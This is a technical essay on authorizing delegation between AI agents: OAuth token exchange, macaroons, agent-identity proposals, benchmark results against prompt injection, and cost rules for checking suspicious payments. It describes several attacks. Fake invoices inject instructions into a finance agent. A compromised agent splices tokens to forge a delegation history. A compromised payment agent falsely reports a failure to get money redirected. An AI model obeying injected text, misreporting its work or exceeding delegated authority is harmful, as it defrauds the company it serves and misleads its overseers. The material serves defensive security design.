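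Wrong labels are far more damaging. CapLease and the permission check before it rely on labels for what each tool does and where each piece of text came from. Xu and colleagues introduced one kind of error at a time into 9,584 security test cases. With correct labels, no unsafe action got through. When they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of unsafe actions got through. Treating outsiders' text as the user's let through 94.1%, and leaving out the organisation's policy let through 1.5%.

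Signing the labels does not help if they were wrong when written. If the finance agent's software records a fraudster's email as an instruction from the manager, the company will still pay the fraudster, and the ledger will only prevent a second payment.

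## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

A company may split its finance agent's job so that the finance agent reads invoices and a separate payment agent pays them. The payment agent then needs permission to act for the finance manager, who may not know this second agent exists. How the payment agent gets that permission affects how much it can do and whether the accounting service can identify which agent is making a request.

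### Sharing a token or issuing a new one

The finance agent could send the payment agent a copy of its own access token. With a bearer token, this works immediately. But the payment agent can then do everything the finance agent can, including reading every invoice, and the token can be stolen from either agent. The accounting service's logs will not show which agent made a request. If DPoP or mutual TLS protects the token, the copy is useless without the finance agent's private key, and sharing the key would undo that protection.

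The other option is a new token for the payment agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, defines a way to trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the manager, and the accounting service treats the payment agent as if it were the manager. In delegation, the new token names both the manager and the payment agent, which shows the service that an agent is acting for the manager.

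The authorization server can limit an impersonation token to some of the manager's powers, to a short time or to a single use. But if the payment agent uses the token to pay the wrong supplier, the accounting service will record that the manager made the payment.

### Token exchange with three parties

Suppose the manager has authorized the finance agent, which now wants the payment agent to schedule a payment.

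1. The finance agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies the manager, and the actor token identifies the finance agent. The request can also name the service where the agent will use the new token and the permissions it wants.
2. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. It issues a token with the manager as the subject and the finance agent as the actor.
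3. The finance agent makes a second request, with the token from step 2 as the subject token and the payment agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server issues a token for the payment agent to use at the accounting service.

The main contents of the final token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "accounting-service",
  "scope": "schedule-payment",
  "act": {
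    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `act` field names the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The accounting service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are for information only, so the service may refuse a request because the payment agent is the current actor, but it may not refuse one because the finance agent appears in the history.

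A subject token can also contain an optional `may_act` field naming a party that may act for the subject. If the manager's token names only the payment agent in that field, the server can refuse to issue a token to any other agent.

Token exchange leaves server operators with several risks to manage. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope of delegated tokens, but the standard does not require a new token to permit less than the subject token exchanged for it. The new token can also last longer, and in their delegation example it expires 59 minutes after the subject token. Revoking the subject token does not automatically revoke tokens the server has issued in exchange for it. If the server does not make the requesting program authenticate itself, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

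### Chain splicing

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported another weakness to the IETF's OAuth mailing list. The authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the token exchange standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) explains how a compromised agent could combine genuine tokens into a record of a delegation that never happened.

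Suppose an attacker controls the finance agent, and the company also has a payroll agent that works only for the head of human resources.

1. The finance agent holds a genuine token with the finance manager as the subject.
2. It obtains the payroll agent's credential, perhaps from a shared log. If the attacker controls the payroll agent too, that agent can log in as usual and hand over its credential.
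3. The finance agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, which finds them valid.
4. The server issues a signed token that names the payroll agent as acting for the finance manager, with the finance agent as the earlier actor.

Nobody authorized the payroll agent to work for the finance manager, but the accounting service receives a properly signed token and has no grounds to reject it.

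The write-up lists five conditions for the attack:

- The system uses nested `act` fields to record delegation over several steps.
- An attacker controls an agent that takes part in more than one chain.
- That agent can present tokens from different chains together.
- The server does not check that the tokens belong together.
- Somebody relies on the recorded history, for example in an audit or when deciding how far to trust a request.

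The finance agent could already act for the manager, so the false history gives the attacker no more of the manager's authority. The attacker benefits if the accounting service lets the payroll agent do things the finance agent can't, or if investigators later blame the wrong agent. In one of Chhaya's scenarios, an agent that normally changes live software only during an approved emergency appears to be taking part in a routine release. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the write-up does not report a test on a running server.

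Chhaya argues that companies will use the history of earlier actors to find out whether a person was involved or to satisfy an auditor, even though the standard tells services to ignore those actors when controlling access. A false history can therefore do harm even if it never gives anyone access.

In the mailing-list thread, Ayesha Dissanayaka agreed that the gap exists but objected to listing every permitted agent in advance, because an agent often discovers which helpers it needs only while working. In Dissanayaka's alternative, the finance agent would first request a token meant for the payment agent from the server, which could check its policy or ask the manager before issuing one. During the exchange, the server would require the subject token's audience to match the actor token's subject. A token meant for the payment agent would not match the payroll agent's credential, so the splice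 would fail.

Chhaya pointed out that a compromised finance agent could ask for a token meant for the payroll agent. The match therefore helps only if the server refuses that request. The match also gets complicated when a company runs many copies of one agent, each with its own identifier. Asking the server at every step takes time, and a server outage would stop all delegation between agents.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services thought the standard needed more guidance but perhaps no new requirements, since each authorization server has to judge its own risks. Lombardo showed that a Microsoft vulnerability Chhaya had cited as a precedent came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to. Chhaya accepted that the connection was weaker than first claimed. Chhaya then asked mainly for the standard to name the attacks because, as far as they knew, no mainstream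 authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains, since nobody has told developers to do so.

### How macaroons let a holder narrow a grant

With token exchange, the finance agent has to ask a server for each narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that the holder can narrow without asking anyone. Narrowing a grant when passing it on is called attenuation.

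A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a message and a secret key into a short value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value.

Suppose the accounting service has a secret key K. It gives the finance agent a macaroon for payments of up to $5,000, and the finance agent wants the payment agent to pay only account 2291. The signatures are:

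s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount at most $5,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "pay only account 2291")

The finance agent's macaroon contains the first caveat and s₁. To narrow it, the finance agent adds the second caveat, uses s₁ as the key to compute s₂, and replaces s₁ with s₂. When the payment agent presents the narrowed macaroon, the accounting service recomputes the sequence from K and compares the last value with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

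The payment agent can add a third caveat in the same way, using s₂ as the key. But it can't remove the second caveat, because the macaroon would then need s₁ as its signature, and the agent can't work out s₁ from s₂. If it changes the account number, the signature the service computes will no longer match s₂. Adding a caveat with a $50,000 limit achieves nothing, because every caveat must hold and the $5,000 limit is still there.

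This protection depends on the finance agent keeping its original macaroon secret. If the payment agent finds s₁ in a shared log, it can use the wider grant instead. A macaroon is also a bearer credential, so a thief who copies the narrow version can use it within its limits.

Caveats can also require confirmation from another service. The finance agent might require an approvals service to confirm that the manager is still logged in. The finance agent creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approvals service and one for the accounting service. After confirming the login, the approvals service uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon. The accounting service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon, so it needs no prior relationship with the approvals service.

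A malicious service that received this second macaroon could try to reuse it elsewhere. To prevent this, the payment agent's software ties it to the main macaroon before sending both, for example by hashing their signatures together.

The main drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Checking requires the secret key K, and anyone with K can also create macaroons or remove their caveats. The payment agent therefore can't verify the macaroon it received until it tries to use it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem, but the usual version is faster and easier to adopt.

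### Adapting these ideas to agents

Several proposals since 2025 add information about agents to such credentials. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify that a client is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed. The proposal builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging people in. The user logs in, registers the agent with the login provider, and issues a delegation token authorizing the agent to do certain tasks.

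The credentials could also describe what the agent is unable to do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent can read text but not watch video. A medical records service that knew this could ask a person to review a specialist's video before the doctor relied on the agent's diagnosis. The paper is a position paper and lists no experiments among its contributions, which are an argument, a technical design and a method for turning plain-language permissions into access rules.

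Agents that run inside one program often share its credentials, so an agent that only needs to read may be able to use another agent's write permission. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) gives each agent its own identity, derived from a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. Before issuing a token, the authorization server compares this hash with the one the company registered and checks that the agent is at an approved step of an approved workflow. The token records the step and the chain of agents, and works only with the requesting agent's key.

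Goswami tested this design on a system of four agents that finds and fixes vulnerable software, and reports that it blocked every threat request. But Goswami leaves the full results for a later publication, so it is hard to judge how demanding the tests were. A company would have to register an agent again whenever its prompt or tools changed. The hash also covers the prompt template, which an agent fills in with new material as it works. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate additions are hard to distinguish from prompt injection, and that the method for telling them apart still needs testing in a range of real situations. Goswami has applied for a patent on the design.

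*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) focuses on the delegation history, which chain splicing can falsify. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) starts with a signed record of what a person authorized and adds a signed entry each time an agent passes the task on. Each signature covers the original authorization and all earlier entries, so moving an entry from the payroll agent's chain to the finance agent's makes its signature invalid. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the record without contacting a server.

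In the first version of HDP, the issuer signs every entry with its own key. A signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded a step, but not that the named agent took it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. HDP also records the permitted scope without enforcing it, so other software has to stop an agent that exceeds it. Dalugoda argues that the protocol is secure because its signatures are strong, but the paper reports no attack tests.

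AgentCap does enforce its limits. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a gateway between agents and their tools, and issue a short-lived token for each action that a written policy allows. When a parent agent delegates to a child, the child's token must satisfy five conditions:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of permitted calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters are the child's values. The action and resource stay the same, so the finance agent can't narrow permission to pay any supplier to permission to pay one supplier when it delegates, as it could with a macaroon. The policy therefore has to make the first token narrow enough. Because d falls at every step, every chain ends.

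Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Test and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

When no attack was present, the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the test and model. The researchers ran each condition only once. They wrote the policies themselves before the evaluation, using descriptions of the tools and tasks. A company with less time or skill might write looser policies.

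These results are mostly about prompt injection. The evidence on delegation comes from separate scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This suggests the rules work as written, but nine attempts are too few to show how well AgentCap would withstand a persistent attacker.

### How much can a compromised sub-agent reach?

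*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) studies delegation under the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's output. It examines whether MCP's authorization rules and the default settings of three agent-building toolkits prevent four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen or replayed token, prompt injection that gets an agent extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

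| System | How they examined it | Threats it prevents by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected its code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected its code | None |
| MCP | Read the July 2026 authorization specification | Theft and replay, in part |

MCP gets partial credit because each of its tokens works at only one server. The three toolkits do not claim to control authorization, so their results show what developers have to add rather than a fault in the code. Dantuluri and Sundi's finer ratings are less reliable, because one table credits MCP with partial support for replacing keys and revoking tokens and another gives it none.

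Many MCP servers fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers, in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that combines several of the defences above. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token, limits it to the sub-task and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its restrictions. Revoking a token also cancels the tokens derived from it.

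The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens the researchers sent, though any correct use of HMAC should do the same. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks that the researchers delegated, so the result mainly confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives. It does not show how narrow a real company's grants would be. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach did not depend on the size of the system, so a company could add a thousand tools without giving an existing sub-agent access to any of them.

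In one boundary test, the attack succeeded by design because an attacker who could present the victim's identity could also use the victim's stolen token. The broker is therefore only as secure as the system that proves each agent's identity.

The tests ran in a synthetic environment without a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test. Their argument for narrow tokens does not depend on these tests, but the tests are weak evidence of how well such a broker would work in a company.

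### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

RFC 8693 is a finished standard, but much of the work on delegation between agents is still in draft. The OAuth working group has made the most progress on passing authority between organisations. IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) describes how a program can exchange a token at its own organisation for a signed grant, then use the grant to get an access token from another organisation. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, invited final comments on the document by 11 May (*Last Call*, 2026), and it was still a draft in July.

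Other drafts come from individuals, and the working group has not necessarily endorsed them. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record of each delegation to the token. Each step could only keep or narrow the scope, and the authorization server could pause to ask the user for consent. The delegating agent could also sign the record, so that a server could not invent a delegation and blame the agent. The agent's signature would not stop a compromised finance agent from signing a harmful delegation. The draft dates from June and expires on 8 December 2026.

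*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for different kinds of token to name the agent acting for a user. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), adds optional evidence about earlier steps in the delegation. The April versions of both drafts were set to expire on 29 October, and NIST's project on agent identity is still at the comment stage.

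Dantuluri and Sundi wrote in August that no standard yet combined narrowing authority at each step, tokens tied to the receiving agent, short lifetimes and checks outside the model. A company that wants all four has to assemble them itself, and its partners may choose a different combination.

### What a narrow grant still permits

A token limited to one payment to one bank account can still name the wrong account. If a fake invoice misleads the finance agent before it delegates the payment, the agent may request a token for the fraudster's account. The payment agent will then make a payment it has permission to make, and a signed history will correctly list the manager, the finance agent and the payment agent.

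AgentCap tries to catch this by checking where important details came from. For example, it can refuse a payment to an account number that appears only in an untrusted document. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o because they used details that the policy did not require AgentCap to check. Others brought in false details through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. In a third group, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, which a gateway for tool calls does not control.

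AgentCap also lets a policy forbid an agent from holding, in one session, two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading salaries and sending email. But the policy's author has to anticipate the combination.

Narrowing the payment agent's token also does not limit what that agent can tell the finance agent. A compromised payment agent could report that the payment failed and ask the finance agent to send the money to another account, much as the research assistant did in agent session smuggling. The finance agent might then use its own, broader token to do something the payment agent could not.

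## When should context override a valid token?

An agent with a valid, narrowly limited token can still pay a fraudster. To catch this, someone has to check the circumstances of the request and be willing to delay a payment that the token allows. But most requests that look odd are honest, so doing this too readily would hold up many legitimate payments.

### Signals and who can fake them

A signal is less useful if an attacker can easily make it look normal.

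| Signal | What might look wrong | How easily can an attacker make it look normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The request comes from an unfamiliar network | Easily, by renting a server nearby, unless the agent has its own fixed addresses |
| Device or software | An unknown program sends the request | Easily if the program only states its name, but not if it must use a key locked in hardware |
| Timing | The agent pays a bill at an hour when it never works | Easily, for a thief who has watched the agent |
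| Amount | The payment is far larger than usual | Easily, but the thief has to settle for less |
| Fit with the task | An agent asked for a summary tries to pay someone | With difficulty, unless the task already involves payments |
| Source of the instruction | The account number appears only in a stranger's email | With difficulty if software records where text came from, easily if a model has to guess |
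| Revocation notice | The issuer has withdrawn the token | Hardly at all, but the thief may finish before the notice arrives |

A request's location and device can reveal a thief using a copied token, but not a prompt injection that misleads the real agent. With a prompt injection, only the amount, the task and the source of the instruction are likely to look wrong. If a fake invoice arrives while the agent is paying invoices, the task looks right too, and the unfamiliar bank account is almost the only warning sign.

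A service can also estimate a caller's location from how long messages take to travel there and back. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) found that this delay could replace the internet address as a signal. An attacker can fake an address with a VPN, which relays traffic through another location, but needs a device in the right area to imitate the delay. The measurement is less useful for an agent on a rented cloud server, because a thief can rent a server in the same data centre.

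### Pay, check or refuse

A simple rule can turn these signals into a decision. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the request is illegitimate.
- *L* is the loss if an illegitimate request goes through.
- *C* is the cost of a reliable check, such as phoning the finance manager on a known number.
- *D* is the cost of refusing an honest request, such as a late fee and an annoyed supplier.

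Let *p* be the probability that the request is dishonest. Honouring the token has an expected harm of *pL*, where *L* is the harm from acting on a dishonest request. Refusing does harm *D* only if the request is honest, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*D*. Checking does harm *C* in either case, assuming the check always gives the right answer. The best option has the lowest expected harm.

Checking is therefore better than paying when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, and refusing is better than checking when *p* is greater than 1 − *C*/*D*. If nobody is available to check, refusing is better than paying when *p* is greater than *D*/(*L* + *D*).

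### The $4,800 payment in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the finance agent's payment requests is illegitimate, and that the agent receives a request to pay $4,800 to an account the company has never paid before. This signal appears in 90% of thefts and in 2% of honest requests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the request is illegitimate is

p = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.45%

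Theft is 45 times more likely given this signal, but the request is still almost certainly legitimate, because about 222 legitimate payments trigger the signal for every theft that does.

Suppose a check costs $2 and refusing an honest payment costs $200.

| What the company knows | Average cost of paying | Cost of checking | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has not looked for the signal | $0.48 | $2 | $199.98 |
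| The account is new | $21.50 | $2 | $199.10 |
| The account is familiar | $0.05 | $2 | $200.00 |

The company should check only payments to new accounts. For every 10,000 payments of this size, honouring every token would lose an average of $4,800 to theft. Checking only payments to new accounts would cost about $880, including losses from the one theft in ten that this policy would miss. Checking every payment would cost $20,000, and refusing all payments to new accounts would cost about $40,500.

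The company needs only a rough estimate of the theft rate. With these costs, checking a flagged payment is worthwhile if more than about 1 request in 108,000 is illegitimate. Refusing without a check would make sense only if *p* were above 99% when someone could check, or above 4% when nobody could. So if the manager is unreachable and the bill cannot wait, the rule favours paying, even to a new account.

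### Losses that are permanent or repeated

*L* should be the loss that remains after any recovery. If the bank could recall four in five fraudulent payments, the average loss on a flagged payment would fall to $4.30, and a $2 check would still be worthwhile. If it could recall 19 in 20, the average loss would be $1.08, and the check would cost more than it saved. An irreversible cryptocurrency transfer is worth checking at a much lower level of suspicion.

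Averages can also be misleading when a single loss would be ruinous. Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing $480,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $4,800, but a small company might survive losing $4,800 and not $480,000. Such a company should set *L* higher than the sum at stake.

An attacker can exploit a rule that is applied to each payment separately by splitting a large payment into small ones. If the thief splits the $4,800 into 48 payments of $100, each has an average loss of about $0.45 with the same signal, so none justifies a $2 check. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists this kind of splitting among attacks on approval systems. The remedy is to set *L* at the total an attacker could take this way before anyone noticed. This requires a running total across payments, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli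 and colleagues, 2026) names limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

An agent that made 10,000 payments a day would raise about 200 false alarms, which would take nearly seven hours to check at two minutes each.

### Zero trust

Many organisations already weigh context when deciding whether to honour a credential. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes systems that do not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. In these systems, a program called the policy engine decides whether to grant access, using information about the request, the person or program making it, the device, the resource's requirements and current threats.

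The policy engine can require a request to meet every one of a fixed set of criteria, or it can add up weighted signals and compare the score with a threshold for the requested resource. If the score is low, the engine can still grant partial access, such as letting someone read a file but not change it. Similarly, the finance agent could keep its access to invoices while its payments are on hold.

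The engine can also evaluate each request alone or consider the user's recent activity. NIST prefers the second method where it is practical. In one of its examples, a human-resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. An engine that tracks earlier requests can send an alert when the total passes 100, even though each request looks ordinary by itself. In another example, an accountant tries to access the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location, and the engine requires stronger proof of identity. That hour may be normal for an agent that works all night, so a company needs a separate record of each agent's usual activity.

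NIST acknowledges that a thief who has both an employee's credentials and computer may still get into the staff database. It also expects the engine to wrongly refuse some requests at first, while administrators adjust the criteria or weights.

### Step-up authentication

A service that doubts a request can ask for a fresh login. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way to do this. For the finance agent, it would work as follows.

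1. The agent asks the accounting service to pay $4,800 and presents its access token.
2. The service decides that the manager's last login was too long ago, or used too weak a method, for this payment. It refuses and returns a challenge stating what it needs. A field called `max_age` gives the greatest acceptable time since the last login, and `acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login.
3. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with these requirements.
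4. The manager logs in, and the server issues a new token that records when and how.
5. The agent repeats its request with the new token.
6. The service checks the login details and makes the payment.

The service can decide when to send a challenge based on its own assessment of risk. In one of Bertocci and Campbell's examples, a shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold that it calculates itself. The standard does not specify how to calculate the threshold, so a company still needs something like the rule above.

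An agent that keeps working for days cannot make an old login look recent by renewing its token, because renewal does not change the recorded login time. The agent can also keep its earlier token for routine requests and use the new one only for the payment, which saves the manager from repeated prompts.

A fresh login shows that the manager was there, but not that the manager saw the account number. European rules for remote payments deal with this by requiring the approval code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues argue that approvals for agents should likewise cover the exact action. Without such a link, a manager misled by the agent could log in to approve one payment and authorize another.

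### Continuous access evaluation

Some signals appear only after the issuer hands out a token. An administrator may disable an account, or security staff may find its password in stolen data. Continuous access evaluation lets the issuer tell services about such events while the token is still in use. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format for these messages, covering both human and "robotic" users. A message can report that an issuer has revoked a session, that a device no longer meets security rules, or that a user's risk level has changed from low to high.

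The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved this as a final standard in September 2025. A companion profile, meant to help different companies' products work together, was still under revision a year later (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system that first covered the company's email, chat and document services. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft's login system, Entra, notifies the service, which then rejects the user's access token, even if it has not expired, and sends the program back to Entra for a new one. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that without this system, a stolen token could keep working for up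 to 90 minutes after the administrator acted.

A fifteen-minute delay would still have been too long to protect Cloudflare's support cases, which the Drift intruder copied in just over three minutes. Microsoft enforces IP address changes instantly because the service can check the address directly. A rule restricting IP addresses can therefore stop a thief at the first request, as one did in the Drift case.

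Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made applications less reliable without removing the risk. With continuous evaluation, it instead lets tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If a notice never reaches a service, a thief may be able to use a stolen token for a day instead of an hour. Continuous evaluation also does not support guest accounts, and a change to an access policy can take up to a day to reach every service.

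### How often are contextual checks wrong?

The best measurements come from people logging in to websites. Wiefling and colleagues studied 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at a Norwegian telecommunications company over about a year. They tested a method that scores each login by features such as the address and browser. For each feature, the method divides how common the value is among all users by how common it is in this user's own history, then multiplies the results together. A browser that many people use but this user never has will therefore raise the score.

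Wiefling and colleagues then simulated attackers who had the right password. The table shows how often the system would challenge a typical honest user with 12 earlier logins, depending on how well the attacker imitated that user and how many attackers the system had to catch.

| Attackers caught | Random location | Right country | Likely location, device and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Every 6th login | Every 4th | Every 4th |
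| 95% | Every 12th | Every 6th | Every 6th |
| 90% | Never | Every 12th | Every 12th |

The system did much worse against real attackers who had studied their victims. Wiefling and colleagues replayed 87 successful account takeovers that the company's security team had identified. Catching 78% of them meant challenging honest users at every sixth login, and catching 90% meant challenging them at every login. The system also needed some login history to work well. For users with only four earlier logins, catching 99% of the attackers who imitated location, device and browser meant challenging every second login. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study, found fewer challenges on a small service, where honest users mostly saw none unless the system had to catch at least 98% of such attackers.

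As a rough guide to how rare theft can be, the 87 takeovers were about 1 in 144,000 of the company's 12.5 million successful logins, though the true number may be higher because some takeovers probably went unnoticed. If illegitimate payments were that rare, the average loss on a payment to a new account would be about $1.50, and the $2 check would no longer be worthwhile. About 3,200 honest payments would trigger the alarm for every theft that did.

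There is less evidence on agents, and it is less encouraging. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods of flagging risky actions, using the AgentDojo tests and the older model GPT-4o. The paper's own method missed 3.9% of risky cases but wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. Another method, Sentinel, missed 5.0% and wrongly flagged 89.8%. All seven flagged more than a third of the harmless cases.

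If the best of these methods had the same error rates on the finance agent's payments, an alarm would raise the chance of theft only from 0.01% to about 0.026%. The average loss on a flagged payment would be $1.26, so even a $2 check would cost more than it saved. The test cases are not ordinary payments, and newer models may do better. But a method that catches nearly every attack can be of little use if it flags a third of honest requests.

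A company can combine several signals to reduce false alarms, but it should not assume they are independent. Someone who travels with a new laptop changes both location and device for one innocent reason, so multiplying the two signals would exaggerate the risk.

### The case against overrides

Developers expect a valid token to work. If a service sometimes refuses one for reasons they cannot foresee, their agents will fail halfway through tasks, and they may respond by asking for broader permissions or turning the check off. Legitimate requests can look suspicious. Microsoft notes that company networks often send login traffic and other traffic through different internet addresses, so a user can appear to have moved when they haven't. In such cases Entra can issue a one-hour token that suspends the service's address check. This keeps people working, but for that hour it removes the check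 that would have stopped a thief using the token from another address.

Refusals are easier to handle when they follow clear rules. A developer can plan for "payments to new accounts need confirmation" but not for an unexplained score. A step-up challenge also specifies what the agent's software must provide for the task to continue. Surapani and colleagues would allow a risk score to trigger an extra check on a permitted action, but not to replace a fixed prohibition.

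An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose, using a copy of the agent's token from strange places until the service cut off the agent, which would stop the company's month-end payments. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse its ability to make users log in again. Attackers might target the scoring software too. Wiefling and colleagues found that a simple version could become overloaded when many users logged in at similar times, although they made it 28 times faster.

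A company can limit this damage by holding the suspicious payment instead of shutting down the agent, and by accepting revocation notices only from issuers it can authenticate. An attacker could still cause delays, but for most payments a delay does much less harm than a theft. For an agent that orders a hospital's urgent supplies, *D* may be larger than *L*, in which case the rule would let more requests through.

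Approval fatigue is harder to deal with. A manager who has approved 222 honest payments may not read the next one carefully, and an attacker can make this worse by flooding the manager with requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven programs for running agents, and none of them limited it. Flooding also often succeeded against the researchers' own defence. Their approvers were simulations and AI models, so these results do not show how often people would give in.

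The rule can take account of an unreliable check. If the check catches a share *r* of illegitimate requests and wrongly refuses a share *f* of honest ones, its average cost is

C + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fD

For the flagged $4,800 payment, a manager who never refused an honest request would need to catch only about one theft in ten for the check to be worthwhile. Wrong refusals matter more than missed thefts, because even if the manager caught every theft, checking would cost more than paying without a check once the manager refused about 10% of honest payments. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, AI approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Refusing 16% of honest payments would cost about $32 per flagged payment, more than the average of $21.50 in theft that the check would prevent.

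In this example, a tired manager is therefore better than no check, as long as nobody treats the manager's approval as proof and drops other safeguards. Raising fewer alarms would help more. If the company found a signal that still appeared in 90% of thefts but in only 0.2% of honest payments instead of 2%, the manager would see about 22 false alarms per theft.

### Why context should only narrow authority

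Suspicious circumstances can justify cutting the finance agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500. Reassuring ones, such as the usual computer, the usual hour and an email saying that the manager approves, should not raise it to $50,000. The agent should be able to do only what both the token and the context allow:

allowed actions = actions the token permits ∩ actions the context permits

An attacker can imitate many of the signals in the table above. If context could enlarge a token's authority, the attacker could use those signals to gain permissions that nobody had granted. Allowing context only to narrow authority limits the attacker to what the token already allowed, even if the imitation is perfect. The issuer also chose the limited scope, and may have had reasons for the $5,000 limit that the accounting service does not know.

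Language models are especially poor judges of claims that someone has authorized an action. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that many models, mostly small ones, approved risky actions far more often when a summary left out the warning that the authorization was unverified. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports that agents approved 15.7% of risky requests on average without related context and 34.0% when they also read advice that resembled an authorization, though the effect varied widely between models.

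Some existing designs follow the rule. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale write that services can use their messages to "attenuate access". Surapani and colleagues describe Biscuit tokens, which resemble macaroons and let a holder add restrictions but not permissions. Okta would also limit what an agent fetches according to who will read its answer. In its example, a chief financial officer's agent works in a shared chat channel, where a junior analyst asks about the pay budget. The officer's token would let the agent fetch executive salaries, but everyone in the channel would then see them. Under Okta's proposal, the agent would fetch only what every member of the channel may read.

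Emergencies sometimes require more authority than a token gives. If a $9,000 repair cannot wait, a $5,000 limit may do real harm. The agent can ask for a new token instead of exceeding its limit, so the decision stays with someone entitled to make it. Likewise, the company may decide to raise the limit of an agent that has made a thousand payments without trouble, but the accounting service should not do so automatically, because a patient attacker could make a thousand small, honest payments to get a higher limit.

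## Should the model or outside software make the check?

Before the finance agent pays $4,800 to an account the company has never paid, either the agent's model or outside software must check whether the payment fits the circumstances. The model could do this because it has read the manager's request and the invoice. The outside software would be an enforcement point, which allows or refuses every action the agent attempts.

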